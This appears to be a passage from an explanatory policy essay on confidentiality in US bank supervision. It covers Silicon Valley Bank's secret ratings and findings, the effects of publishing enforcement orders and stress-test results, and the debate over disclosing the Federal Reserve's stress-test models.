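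SVB's composite CAMELS rating was a satisfactory 2 every year from 2017 to 2021, and its liquidity rating was 1, the best available. Supervisors first downgraded the bank on 17 August 2022, cutting its management and composite ratings to 3 and its liquidity rating to 2. Even then they told the bank that its liquid assets were sufficient. But the bank's own stress tests showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days at the end of August. Managers called the shortfall "operational", meaning that SVB had the assets but had not yet arranged to raise cash against them, and supervisors accepted this explanation. In October the managers changed the test's assumptions, which reduced the calculated shortfall without adding any cash.

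The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* reports that in January 2023 staff still thought SVB's liquidity rating might go either up or down. In mid-February, a briefing for the Board of Governors named SVB as an example of a bank with significant safety and soundness risks. Supervisors had planned a memorandum of understanding, a private enforcement action, after the August 2022 downgrade, but it was still a draft when the bank failed nearly seven months later.

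### Did privacy make anyone more candid?

The file only partly supports the claim about blunt examiners. In a letter of May 2022, examiners told SVB's directors outright that their risk-management programme was not effective, which they might have hesitated to say in public. They were much gentler about interest-rate risk, which did most to sink the bank. SVB had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the breaches were evident in three successive annual examinations. Examiners raised their concerns only in written advisories or spoken remarks, if at all, and made no formal finding on interest-rate risk until November 2022. The New York Times' *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures* (2023) criticised findings that lacked urgency and language weakened by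 technical jargon.

The review traces much of this timidity to pressures inside the Federal Reserve. Staff said the culture shifted after 2018 towards lightening the burden on banks and demanding more proof before acting. The hours scheduled for supervising SVB fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, though the pandemic explains part of the drop. A new team took over in 2021 and considered a downgrade that autumn, but hesitated to overturn a satisfactory rating that was only a few months old. Secrecy did not cause these pressures, but it prevented outsiders from countering them, because they did not know that supervisors had a decision to make.

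There is less evidence about the bank's own candour. One SVB director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, which directors do not tell shareholders. Managers also reported in October 2022 that they now expected rising rates to reduce the bank's income, after predicting the opposite. Yet even after fifteen or twenty years of confidential supervision, managers had little contact with supervisors about their plan to sell bonds and raise capital until they announced it. An earlier conversation about the plan would have been the most useful one, since the announcement set off the run.

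### What outsiders could have known

Most of the problems that caused Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) to fail were public. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* sets out what SVB's filings showed. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, against an average of 41% at comparable banks, and bonds made up 55% of its assets, against 25%. Companies must disclose unrealised losses (the fall in value of bonds they have not sold), and SVB's came to about $15 billion, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity.

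Some investors did the calculation, and bets against Silicon Valley Bank's shares began rising in April 2022. A *Financial Times* article in February 2023 drew attention to the bank's bond holdings. But on 1 March 2023, nine days before the bank closed, 12 stock analysts rated the shares a "buy", 11 a "hold" and one a "sell". The credit rating agencies had kept their ratings stable for years. Money and Banking's *The Extraordinary Failures Exposed by Silicon Valley Bank's Collapse* describes this as a failure of market discipline by investors who either did not notice or did not care.

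SVB was harder for supervisors to pick out before it failed than afterwards, because the danger came from its combination of unrealised losses and uninsured deposits. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* cites a study in which 10% of banks had larger unrealised losses than SVB and 1% had a higher share of uninsured deposits.

Outsiders could not see the 31 findings, the ratings or the failed internal stress tests. The stress tests would have been the most useful to them, because they showed that SVB, by its own estimate, could not raise enough cash. The results were also facts about the bank rather than its supervisors' opinions, so SVB could have published them without breaking any secrecy rule, as long as it left out the examiners' views.

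### Would publication have forced repair or started the run sooner?

Whether publishing SVB's ratings would have helped depositors probably depends on the date. For most of the period, publication would have reassured people, because until August 2022 supervisors officially considered the bank's liquidity strong. Depositors who relied on that grade would have been worse informed than those who read the bank's accounts.

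The best time to publish the letter about liquidity was November 2021. SVB's share price peaked on the 15th of that month, less than two weeks after the letter. The bank could have raised new capital on good terms, and rising interest rates had not yet greatly reduced the value of its bonds, so depositors who read the letter would have had little reason to withdraw their money. Publication might have succeeded where private criticism failed, or it might have had no effect, since the letter concerned planning and assumptions rather than losses, and investors later ignored much clearer figures in the bank's accounts.

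By August 2022 the risk had changed. Deposits were falling, the bonds had large unrealized losses, and supervisors had just found the bank's management less than satisfactory. The run in March 2023 suggests how depositors might have reacted to that finding. On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in capital. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, for a total of about 85% of its deposits. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) attributes the run partly to the bank's poor communication of its plan. By comparison, customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days in 2008 from Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail.

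If a bank's own account of its repair plan could do that, an official grade of 3 could plausibly have done it too. So the defenders of secrecy are right that publishing a fragile bank's bad grade is dangerous. But their argument also assumes that the bank and its supervisors will use the time they gain from secrecy. SVB had not finished the work 16 months after the liquidity findings.

### Was supervision to blame?

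All of this is weak evidence about secrecy if supervision had little to do with SVB's failure. The Barr review blamed SVB's directors and managers first, then supervisors who underestimated the risks and were slow to act on those they saw, and finally the looser rules and softer approach that followed a 2018 law. It estimated that under the older rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. *How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors*, a 2025 article by Greg Feldberg, Carey Mott and Jill Cetina, emphasises the rules in its title.

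Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor who now teaches at Harvard, argues in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that supervision of Silicon Valley Bank fell woefully short. He says supervisors are supposed to catch risks at banks that comply with the rules, and the bank's reported capital was comfortably above the minimum. Supervisors watched how the bank managed its liquidity and paid too little attention to how much it had. They also failed to react strongly when managers responded to bad model results by changing the model.

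The banking industry drew a different lesson from the same file. A witness from the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervision had come to resemble management consulting and lost sight of the core risks to a bank's finances. The findings partly support this, since 13 concerned technology and data and one concerned interest rates. But six concerned liquidity, which is a core financial risk, and the institute's members would like fewer findings of any kind. Neither side could have argued its case precisely without the published file.

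Tarullo adds several cautions. The public usually sees inside supervision only after a bank has failed, so nobody can count the failures that supervisors prevented. Decisions that were reasonable at the time look foolish in hindsight. Official reviews include only some of the facts, sometimes perhaps to protect somebody, and even the SVB file seldom shows whether a superior overruled a junior examiner who had warned of a problem. Congress has also never specified how safe supervision should make banks, so almost any failure can be blamed partly on supervision.

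Tarullo's account also suggests that public attention can press supervisors to be lenient as well as tough. In good times few people want banks to lend less. When the agencies proposed guidance on commercial property lending in January 2006, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many of them with heavy losses on such loans. The proposal was, however, a general policy rather than a finding about one bank.

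### What happened when enforcement orders became public

The closest thing to an experiment began in 1989, when Congress responded to a wave of failures among savings and loan associations (lenders that specialised in mortgages) by requiring bank regulators to publish their formal enforcement orders. Regulators had generally kept these orders private until then. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares a sample of orders from before and after the change.

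Regulators issued more orders, and issued them sooner. They also relied more on signals that the public could see, and the orders became longer and more complex and contained more boilerplate. Regulators intervened sooner and more often in counties where more people read newspapers. Much else changed around 1989, but a new law applies everywhere at once, so the stronger response in those counties suggests that publicity itself had an effect.

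These results partly support both sides. More and earlier action fits Conti-Brown's view that officials work harder when people are watching, and SVB's supervisors failed to deliver it. The boilerplate fits the defenders' view that public documents are less frank. The greater reliance on public signals is perhaps the most worrying result, because examiners go into a bank to learn what those signals miss.

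The banks fared worse in some ways. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*, citing a July 2020 draft of the study, reports that banks that received an order after publication began were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than those that had received one in private. They also failed 74% faster, or nearly nine months earlier, as depositors withdrew their money, even though their capital ratios improved by 1% relative to banks without orders.

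The withdrawals are very strong evidence for the defenders' claim that bad news drives depositors away. The extra failures are harder to interpret. In 1991 Congress also told regulators to act promptly when a bank's capital ran low, which may have sped up closures regardless of what depositors did. Closing a bank earlier can also limit the damage. In the 1980s regulators let insolvent savings and loans stay open while their losses mounted, and taxpayers paid much of the bill. To show whether failing nine months earlier increased losses or reduced them, the study would need to separate the banks that failed because of publicity from those that would have failed anyway.

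Enforcement can harm local economies whether or not it is published. Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues (2014), in *The real effects of regulatory enforcement actions*, found that severe actions against banks operating in a single local market temporarily reduced income growth and the number of businesses there, and raised unemployment. Their study does not isolate the effect of publication.

The larger difficulty is that formal orders differ from examination findings. Regulators issue orders to a minority of banks, usually after private pressure has failed, and lawyers go over the wording. Findings are far more numerous and mostly concern faults that banks go on to correct. If findings were published, depositors might panic at the first few and then learn to ignore them, or they might run from banks that had only minor faults. We cannot learn from a study of orders which would happen. SVB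 never received a formal order, so regulators disclosed nothing about it under the 1989 law.

### Do the ratings contain anything markets lack?

The FFIEC's recent review of the research, mentioned above, concluded that secret ratings contain information that outsiders cannot readily get. If they only repeated what investors already knew, there would be little reason to hide or publish them. Tarullo reads the wider literature on supervision as suggesting, on the whole, that it has made banks safer, although the studies ask different questions and reach inconsistent conclusions.

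Most of these studies come from researchers at the banking agencies, because few others can obtain the ratings. Outsiders therefore have little chance to repeat the work, although that does not make it wrong. One study by Mehdi Beyhaghi and three colleagues, which Tarullo quotes, found that examiners grade more harshly after periods of stress and more leniently during booms. A rating therefore reflects the conditions of the time as well as the state of the bank, and SVB got its best liquidity grades during a boom.

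A rating can also be informative on average but misleading about a particular bank. From April 2022, the investors betting against SVB judged its prospects more accurately than its supervisors did in their liquidity rating.

This research measures how much the ratings reveal while they are secret, and publishing them might change that. If a grade of 3 could cause a run on a bank, its managers would fight harder to avoid one and examiners would be more reluctant to give one, so the published grade might reveal less than the secret grade does now. The United States has never routinely published the full findings or safety ratings of its banks, so nobody has data on how examiners would grade if it did.

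### Conti-Brown's three remedies

Conti-Brown's Brookings essay offers three reforms, starting with the most drastic, and suggests that an expert panel should at least study the question.

The first proposal, which has the weakest support of the three, is to abolish the category of confidential supervisory information. This would give customers, investors and scholars all the information they lack, but it would also expose banks to all the dangers that defenders of secrecy describe, including a run on a bank that is still fixing its problems. The evidence from 1989 suggests that the danger to depositors' confidence is real, and that examiners would respond to disclosure partly by writing less.

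The second option is to publish selected items, such as redacted examination reports or final CAMELS ratings. Redaction could protect what bankers said in confidence, which weakens the claim that publication would make banks less candid. But the claim that publication could cause runs is stronger here, because a single number is easier to understand, and to panic over, than a long report. Waiting 90 or 180 days, as some commenters on the 2026 ratings proposal suggested, does not solve this. The longer delay would have made SVB's downgrade of 17 August 2022 public on 13 February 2023, less than four weeks before the run, when the bank was far weaker than it had been in August. The shorter delay would have made it public in mid-November, which does not look safe either. Selective publication makes more sense for findings about the treatment of customers, because they are unlikely to cause a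 run and the people affected could act on them.

The third proposal is to stop destroying old records and release everything after a fixed period. Conti-Brown would prefer a wait of years but would accept decades, and he points out that the Federal Reserve already publishes its monetary policy deliberations after five years. This proposal holds up best against the defenders' claims. Depositors are unlikely to run because of what an examiner wrote five years earlier. Release would come too late to help the investors and customers of the time, but supervisors would know that somebody would eventually compare their judgements with the outcome, including at banks that did not fail. A bank might still be more guarded if it expected its remarks to come out while the same managers were in charge. That is a reason to choose ten years over five, but it hardly justifies the 25 years that the OCC has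 proposed.

The release of the SVB file offers a way to check how much that guardedness matters. The Federal Reserve published its confidential letters within weeks of the failure. The FDIC reviewed its own supervision of Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, which failed the same spring, but did not release the underlying documents. Banks under the Federal Reserve have therefore known since April 2023 that their examination letters may become public soon after a failure, while banks under the FDIC have had less reason to expect it. If candour depends on secrecy as heavily as the defenders say, banks under the Federal Reserve should have become less forthcoming than those under the FDIC. The agencies hold the records that would show whether they did.

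## Why are stress-test results published, and what has publication done?

The Federal Reserve began publishing stress-test results in 2009 because secrecy about the largest US banks was doing more harm than disclosure seemed likely to do. Investors already suspected these banks of hiding ruinous mortgage losses. Officials decided to test them all and name the weak ones, and in 2010 Congress required the results to be published. A large bank now has a public stress-test result as well as a confidential examination file.

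### Naming banks in the middle of a panic

Michael Barr, who later led the review of Silicon Valley Bank, worked at the Treasury during the 2009 stress test. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), he writes that by the autumn of 2008 large banks could not credibly answer questions about their losses because their holdings were so complex and opaque. Investors assumed the worst and drove down bank shares, which made it harder for the banks to raise the capital that would have reassured them.

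The usual argument for secrecy applies when depositors and investors have not yet noticed a bank's weakness. In 2009 they suspected every large bank, so secrecy hurt the strong banks and no longer protected the weak ones.

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve tested 19 banks against the same hypothetical recession, deeper and longer than forecasters expected, with a further steep fall in house prices. Supervisors checked the banks' data and assumptions, estimated the losses on each kind of loan, and calculated how much capital each bank would need to survive and keep lending. In May they published the scenario, an outline of the method and the result for each bank by name. Ten banks needed more capital, $75 billion in all, and had six months to raise it.

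Confidence in banks improved in 2009 after officials published stress-test results showing that ten banks needed more capital. Bank shares recovered, nine of the ten banks raised the money privately by the deadline, and the price of insurance against a large bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis. The combined shortfall was more than thirty times the $2.25 billion that Silicon Valley Bank set off a run by announcing it wanted to raise in 2023.

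Public money probably explains most of the difference. Congress had set up a rescue fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which could supply the missing capital to a bank that could not find investors. A bad result would therefore reduce the shareholders' stake without closing the bank. The FDIC was also guaranteeing much of the banks' borrowing. It also helped that the figures came from supervisors instead of the banks, and that a common scenario let investors compare banks.

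The rescue fund also strengthened the public's claim to see the results, because taxpayers already held stakes in all but one of the 19 institutions, which had received almost $190 billion between them. Barr has reason to think well of the response because he helped to design it. The test also came alongside so much other support that nobody can isolate the effect of publication. But the episode shows that officials can publish bad news about named banks during a panic without making the panic worse, if they also offer a way to fix the problems.

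The Federal Reserve kept each bank's figures private when it began annual stress tests in 2011, then resumed publishing results for named banks in 2012.

### From an imagined recession to a capital requirement

The annual test now does more than inform investors, because since 2020 its results have helped to set how much capital each large bank must hold. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes the calculation, which has five steps:

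1. The Federal Reserve writes a scenario, a severe recession described by the paths of 28 variables such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates.
2. Each bank sends in detailed data on its loans, securities and trading.
3. The Federal Reserve feeds the scenario and the data into 21 models of its own, which estimate the bank's revenue, expenses and losses over nine quarters. It assumes that the bank does not shrink, since a bank could otherwise appear healthy by refusing to lend.
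4. From these estimates it projects the bank's capital ratio in every quarter. This is the owners' money as a percentage of the bank's assets, with risky assets counting for more than safe ones.
5. It takes the lowest ratio in the nine quarters and compares it with the ratio at the start.

Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock, and the most interconnected banks must survive the default of the trading partner that owes them most.

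The fall in the ratio then determines the stress capital buffer, a cushion that the bank must hold on top of the ordinary minimum of 4.5%. The projection leaves out dividends to ordinary shareholders, so the formula adds a year's worth of them:

*Stress capital buffer = (starting ratio − lowest ratio) + (four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets), or 2.5% if that is higher.*

Suppose a bank has $400 billion of risk-weighted assets and $48 billion of capital, a ratio of 12%. Over the first six quarters of the scenario, it earns $20 billion before losses, then loses $32 billion on loans and securities. Ignoring tax, its capital falls by $12 billion to $36 billion before recovering, which lowers the ratio by 3 percentage points to 9%. The bank plans to pay $2 billion in dividends over the next year, which adds another 0.5 percentage points, so its buffer is 3.5%.

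Adding this to the 4.5% minimum gives a requirement of 8%, or $32 billion, which leaves the bank $16 billion to spare. If it used that up and started using the buffer, it would face automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. (The very largest banks must also hold a surcharge.) For a safer bank whose ratio fell by 1.2 points and whose dividends came to 0.4%, the formula would give 1.6%, but the bank would still have to hold the 2.5% floor.

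The formula also shows why banks care about the details of the models. For the bank in this example, a model change that moves the result by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $400 million of capital.

### The results for June 2026

The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks this year against a hypothetical recession in which unemployment peaked at 10%, house prices fell by 30% and commercial property prices fell by 39%. In the test, the banks lost more than $708 billion, including about $200 billion on credit cards, $160 billion on loans to businesses and $75 billion on commercial property. Their combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, from 12.8% before the recession to 11.2% at its lowest, according to the full results (Federal Reserve, 2026). No bank's ratio fell below the 4.5% minimum.

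This was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). The Federal Reserve attributed it to higher interest income, which more than made up for higher loan losses and smaller gains on bonds, and said the scenario was about as severe as the previous one. Barr, a member of its Board of Governors, had objected to the test months before the results came out. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he complained that the board had adopted several model changes that made the test milder, while leaving out others that would have kept it realistic. The smaller fall may therefore reflect stronger banks, an easier test or both.

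The results did not change any bank's capital requirement, because the Federal Reserve (2026) had voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

| Information about each bank | Public? |
|---|---|
| Projected revenue, expenses, losses and pre-tax income | Yes |
| Projected capital ratios, including the lowest | Yes |
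| Stress capital buffer | Yes |
| Detailed loan and trading data that the bank submits | No |
| Examiners' view of how the bank plans its capital | No |
| Supervisory ratings and examination findings | No |

The public items mostly appear every June, although some banks with less than $250 billion in assets take the test only every other year. These items are estimates of what would happen to each bank under stress, made by applying the same models to every bank. The private items are the bank's raw data and the examiners' opinions of the people who run it.

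Until the 2020 reform, the Federal Reserve could publicly object to a bank's plan for paying out capital because it judged that the bank planned badly, even if the bank's projected capital ratios were high enough. It objected to Citigroup's plan on those grounds in March 2014. Citigroup's shares fell by about 5% the next day, but depositors did not run. Banks complained that these judgements were subjective. The reform abolished the objection and turned the review of capital planning into an ordinary examination, so its conclusions became confidential.

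The Citigroup case suggests that a large bank can survive published criticism of its management in calm times, at least when the criticism is published with reassuring capital figures. Citigroup also had far more varied sources of funding than Silicon Valley Bank, so the case is weak evidence of how a smaller, more fragile bank would fare.

The published figures also have a large gap, because they measure whether a bank would run short of capital but not whether it could raise cash quickly if depositors left. Silicon Valley Bank had grown so fast that it was not due to take the test until 2024. The main scenarios at the time assumed falling interest rates, which would have raised the value of the bonds that ruined the bank. If it had taken the test earlier, it might have published a good result that reassured depositors when they needed a warning.

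### What investors learned from the results

Researchers can use public share prices to measure how investors respond to stress tests, usually with an event study. They use the whole market's movement on a given day to predict how a bank's shares should have moved, and treat the difference between the actual and predicted movement as the reaction to the news.

Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino used this method on the 2009 test in *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014). They found that investors had largely worked out for themselves which banks would need more capital, but not how much. When the results came out, shares did worse at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected. Morgan and his coauthors concluded that the test had helped calm the panic by giving investors information they needed.

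Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner looked at later tests as well, in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017). They measured the size of each share-price movement regardless of its direction, because rises and falls can cancel out in an average. If one bank's shares rise by 3% on good news and another's fall by 3% on bad news, the average is zero, although investors have learned something about both. Share prices moved more than usual when results came out, trading increased, and the effects seemed stronger for riskier banks and those with more debt. They found no sign that official results had led private analysts to do less research.

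Both studies support publication, though most of their authors worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The studies show that supervisors know things about banks that investors do not, and that investors use this information when it is published. Price movements cannot show whether publication made the banking system safer.

Supporters of the tests often point to the growth in capital. The tested banks' capital ratios have more than doubled since 2009, and their capital has grown by over $1 trillion, according to *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a memo by Federal Reserve staff (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025). But officials raised capital requirements in several ways over those years, and a requirement binds a bank whether or not anybody publishes it. Publication may have helped mainly by making it harder for officials to relax the tests quietly.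 Lisa Cook, another governor, includes credibility with the public among the tests' achievements (*Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026).

### When disclosure can do harm

Economists who study the theory of disclosure are more cautious. Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra, in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (2014), accept that publication can discipline banks but describe several ways it can backfire. Banks protect one another by lending and trading among themselves, and this may stop once everyone knows which bank is likely to need help. Managers may choose investments that look good in the test over sounder ones. Creditors may overreact to a bad result because each is guessing how the others will react. And if traders rely on official figures, supervisors will learn less from share prices. The study by Flannery and his colleagues is some evidence against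 this last worry.

Goldstein and Yaron Leitner modeled the loss of mutual protection in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018). To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten banks must each sell an asset for at least $80 to survive. Six of the assets are worth $100 and four are worth $60. Buyers can't tell which are which, so they offer the average, $84, and all ten banks survive. If the regulator publishes the true values, the four banks with $60 assets fail.

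Now suppose only four assets are worth $100 and six are worth $60. Buyers offer $76 and every bank fails. Publishing the true values saves the four strong banks, but the regulator could save more banks by publishing less. If it gave a "pass" to the four strong banks and four of the weak ones, their assets would be worth exactly $80 on average, and all eight would survive.

In this example, secrecy is best when people think well of banks on average, and some disclosure is best when they don't. That fits what happened in 2009, but it fits less well with publishing every June, in good times as well as bad. One explanation is that a regulator who published only in a crisis would cause alarm simply by announcing a test. Yearly publication also lets people judge the regulator's accuracy before they need to rely on it. The vague "pass" is risky because it also works only if buyers trust it, and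 they may stop trusting it when a bank that passed gets into trouble.

On 23 July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors published stress-test results for 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of just €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed. Four months later Ireland needed an €85 billion rescue, largely because its government had guaranteed its banks' debts and could not afford to cover the banks' losses.

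European supervisors published their test results, but the test was too lenient. For example, they applied losses only to the government bonds that banks held for trading, not to the much larger amount that banks said they would keep until repayment. Europe had no common fund ready to put capital into banks that failed the test, so supervisors had reason to avoid finding large shortfalls.

Ireland's central bank tried again in March 2011, after the rescue. It hired the investment firm BlackRock to estimate loan losses, found that four banks needed €24 billion, and published the figures with rescue money available to cover the shortfall. Private investors bought a large stake in Bank of Ireland that summer. The rescue changed much else between the two Irish tests, but they fit the American experience that publication helped when the test was severe and somebody could cover the shortfall.

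### Publishing the test itself

The Federal Reserve published stress-test results for named banks every year but withheld the full details of the models that produced them. It described its approach to scenarios in 2013, and from 2019 it listed the main variables in each model and gave some information about the models' structure. A bank could learn roughly which risks counted against it but could not calculate its exact result.

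Banks objected that the stress test had become a binding rule. A federal agency must normally publish such a rule in draft and respond to comments. Before 2020 the Federal Reserve could treat the test as a supervisory tool, but the stress capital buffer turned the output of its unpublished models into a binding capital requirement. On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios, citing an "evolving legal landscape". The Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and other business groups sued it anyway the next day.

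The board voted 6–1 in October 2025 to propose publishing the models for the first time, as GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reported. The documents it released for comment already contained each model's equations, variables and coefficients (the numbers that set how much each variable counts), along with its known limitations and the alternatives staff had considered. The board also released the draft scenarios for 2026.

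On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final rules, again by 6–1 (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The fullest account comes from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. According to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the rules largely follow the proposals of 2025:

- The Federal Reserve will ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on any important change to its models.
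- From 2028 it will calculate each bank's buffer from the average of its last two annual results, if the bank took the test in both years.
- Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

Averaging would reduce sudden changes. If the ratio of the bank in the earlier example fell by 3 points one year and 2 the next, with dividends still at 0.5%, its buffer would be 3% in the second year instead of 2.5%. The Federal Reserve expects the rules to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

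Barr cast the only vote against the final rules. He warned that they would significantly weaken the stress test and, with it, the banks' ability to withstand a crisis.

### The case for showing banks the models

Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, led the reform. She argues that a bank should be able to see the rules it has to follow, and that officials should not set capital requirements in a way that is "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny" (regreport.info's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025)). She also regretted that the board had acted only after a lawsuit became inevitable, according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

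The fairness argument is strong where the test sets a legal requirement. Models contain mistakes, and a mistake can cost a bank billions of dollars. In 2024 Goldman Sachs asked the Federal Reserve to reconsider its capital buffer, and the Fed reduced it from 6.4% to 6.2%. A bank that can see the model's equations has a better chance of showing where an estimate went wrong.

The staff memo adds that a bank that understands its future requirement can plan better and lend more. It also predicts that academics and analysts will suggest improvements and that investors will judge each bank's risks more accurately. Governor Stephen Miran, responding to the draft scenarios in a statement issued by the Federal Reserve (2025), supported openness without reservation but said that the assumptions behind the 2026 scenario appeared largely implausible. His response suggests the kind of criticism that outsiders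 might offer.

The public gains less from the models than the banks do. A bank can reproduce its result by putting its own data into the equations. Academics can criticise the equations but cannot rerun the test, because the detailed data on each bank's loans remain confidential. Interest in the scenarios, at least, has been limited so far. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* reports five comments.

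### Gaming the test

Barr's main objection to full disclosure is that banks will use the stress-test models to look safer without becoming safer. He compares it to handing out the questions before an exam. AI developers can similarly tune a model to a test whose contents they know.

Banks had already done this with much less information. In the late 2010s some bought "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the contracts were short-term, and renewing them as a real recession approached would have been very expensive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

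Publishing the models gives banks a less visible way to hold too little capital for their risks. Suppose the Federal Reserve's models predict losses of 4% on one kind of business loan, while a bank's own analysts expect 7%. The bank can make more of these loans, earn the higher interest that comes with the higher risk, and hold capital for only part of that risk. *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) adds that many banks may buy into the same assets whose risk the models underestimate, so one model error could endanger the whole financial system.

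This kind of gaming depends on errors in the models. If the models measured every risk correctly, a bank could improve its result only by taking less risk, and publication would be harmless. Supporters of publication can fairly reply that it helps people find the errors. Barr answers that banks will report only the errors that cost them money, so each round of comments will push requirements down.

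The first round fits his prediction, though it is a very small sample. After receiving the five comments on the scenarios, the board made two revisions to the market shock, which reduced the shocks to certain mortgage securities and commodities (Federal Reserve, 2026). It said the revisions made the shocks more consistent and plausible, and it may well have been right. The evidence would be stronger if several years of comments led to hardly any changes that raised requirements.

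The test's timing gives some protection against banks rearranging their holdings to suit the scenario. The test starts from each bank's balance sheet on a fixed date, which used to be 31 December, before the scenario came out in February. The Federal Reserve now plans to publish draft scenarios around 15 October, so it proposed moving the balance-sheet date to 30 September. The 2026 test lacked this protection, because banks saw the draft on 24 October 2025 and the test used their balance sheets from the end of December. Any rearranging would have gained them little, because the results did not affect their buffers.

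Changing the date does not stop banks from studying the models all year, or the guides, which are the published ranges within which the Federal Reserve will set each variable. The proposed guide for share prices, for example, starts with a fall of 50% and adds half of the past year's rise, or subtracts half of the past year's fall, up to 10 points. A market that had risen by 16% over the previous year would therefore fall by 58% in the scenario, and one that had fallen by 16% would fall by 42%. This sensibly makes the test harsher after a boom, but anyone can work out the size of the fall in advance.

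Under the proposed guides, yields on five-year and ten-year government bonds would also fall in every main scenario. A bank that had bet heavily on low interest rates, as Silicon Valley Bank had, would do well on the test year after year. The 2026 market shock included sharply rising rates, but only banks with large trading businesses faced it.

### Stagnation and the "model monoculture"

Barr also expects the models to become outdated. Banks keep inventing products, and the Federal Reserve used to adjust its models each year to keep up. It must now consult the public before any material change. The proposal defined a material change as one that would move a single bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by at least 0.1. Adding a model for a risky new product would probably meet that threshold.

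He cites the history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies that the government took over in 2008. Their regulator had tested them for years with a published model. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) that the regulator never updated the model's estimates while the rule was in force, and that the fall in house prices it assumed was too mild. Both faults made the model badly underestimate losses when the housing market collapsed. The case shows how dangerous it can be to leave a model unchanged, but the regulator could have updated this one even though it was public, and regulators can neglect secret models too.

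Barr saw the decision to leave buffers unchanged until 2027 as the start of the stagnation he had predicted, because it ignored newer information about the banks' risks. Bowman defended the delay as a chance to correct the models first. A single delay during the changeover is weak evidence for Barr's prediction, but his case would be much stronger if the board also postponed updates after 2027.

The Federal Reserve's staff recommended publication, but they conceded two of his points in their memo. They warned that disclosure could delay important changes while risks build up in areas that the test treats lightly, and could contribute to a "model monoculture". At present, the large banks and the Federal Reserve each have their own models, and the differences between these may reveal a risk that one of them has missed. If the official models are public and determine how much capital a bank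 must hold, managers have less reason to invest in their own, and banks could end up with the same blind spots.

The two sides also disagree about how much the new models lower capital requirements. Barr calculated that three groups of models, covering loans, trading and operational failures, would have raised projected capital by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The staff put the overall reduction in buffers at 0.23 points on average, based on the 2024 and 2025 tests. Both figures can be right, because the new model of banks' income projects less income than the old one, which cancels most of the reduction. Barr doubts that this offset will last, because the income model relies partly on the industry's own estimates, which banks would have an incentive to make more optimistic. The board has since asked for comments on improving the part of the model that covers income other than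 interest.

### Separating the test from the capital requirement

Barr would instead stop using the test to set buffers. Most banks would hold a fixed buffer of 2.5%, and banks with large trading businesses would hold more under an ordinary published rule. The Federal Reserve would still publish each bank's results, but it could keep its models private and change them freely because no legal requirement would depend on them. It could also run several scenarios a year, including unusual ones. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, similarly wants the test to become a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

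Barr acknowledges that a fixed buffer would fit individual banks less well than one based on their own results, and he would let the board set special requirements for particular banks in exceptional cases. Banks would still face consequences from models they could not inspect, since a poor published result can hurt a bank's share price even if it triggers no requirement. Banking Dive reported that the Bank Policy Institute rejected the idea as poor policy and as inconsistent with the law and with the Federal Reserve's commitments to the public and a federal court.

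The board could still adopt Barr's plan, but it would have to build new models to get the benefit. In October 2025, Barr argued that the board should ask whether to disclose its existing models before disclosing them, because it could not undo the disclosure.

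## How does the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decide what is public and what is protected?

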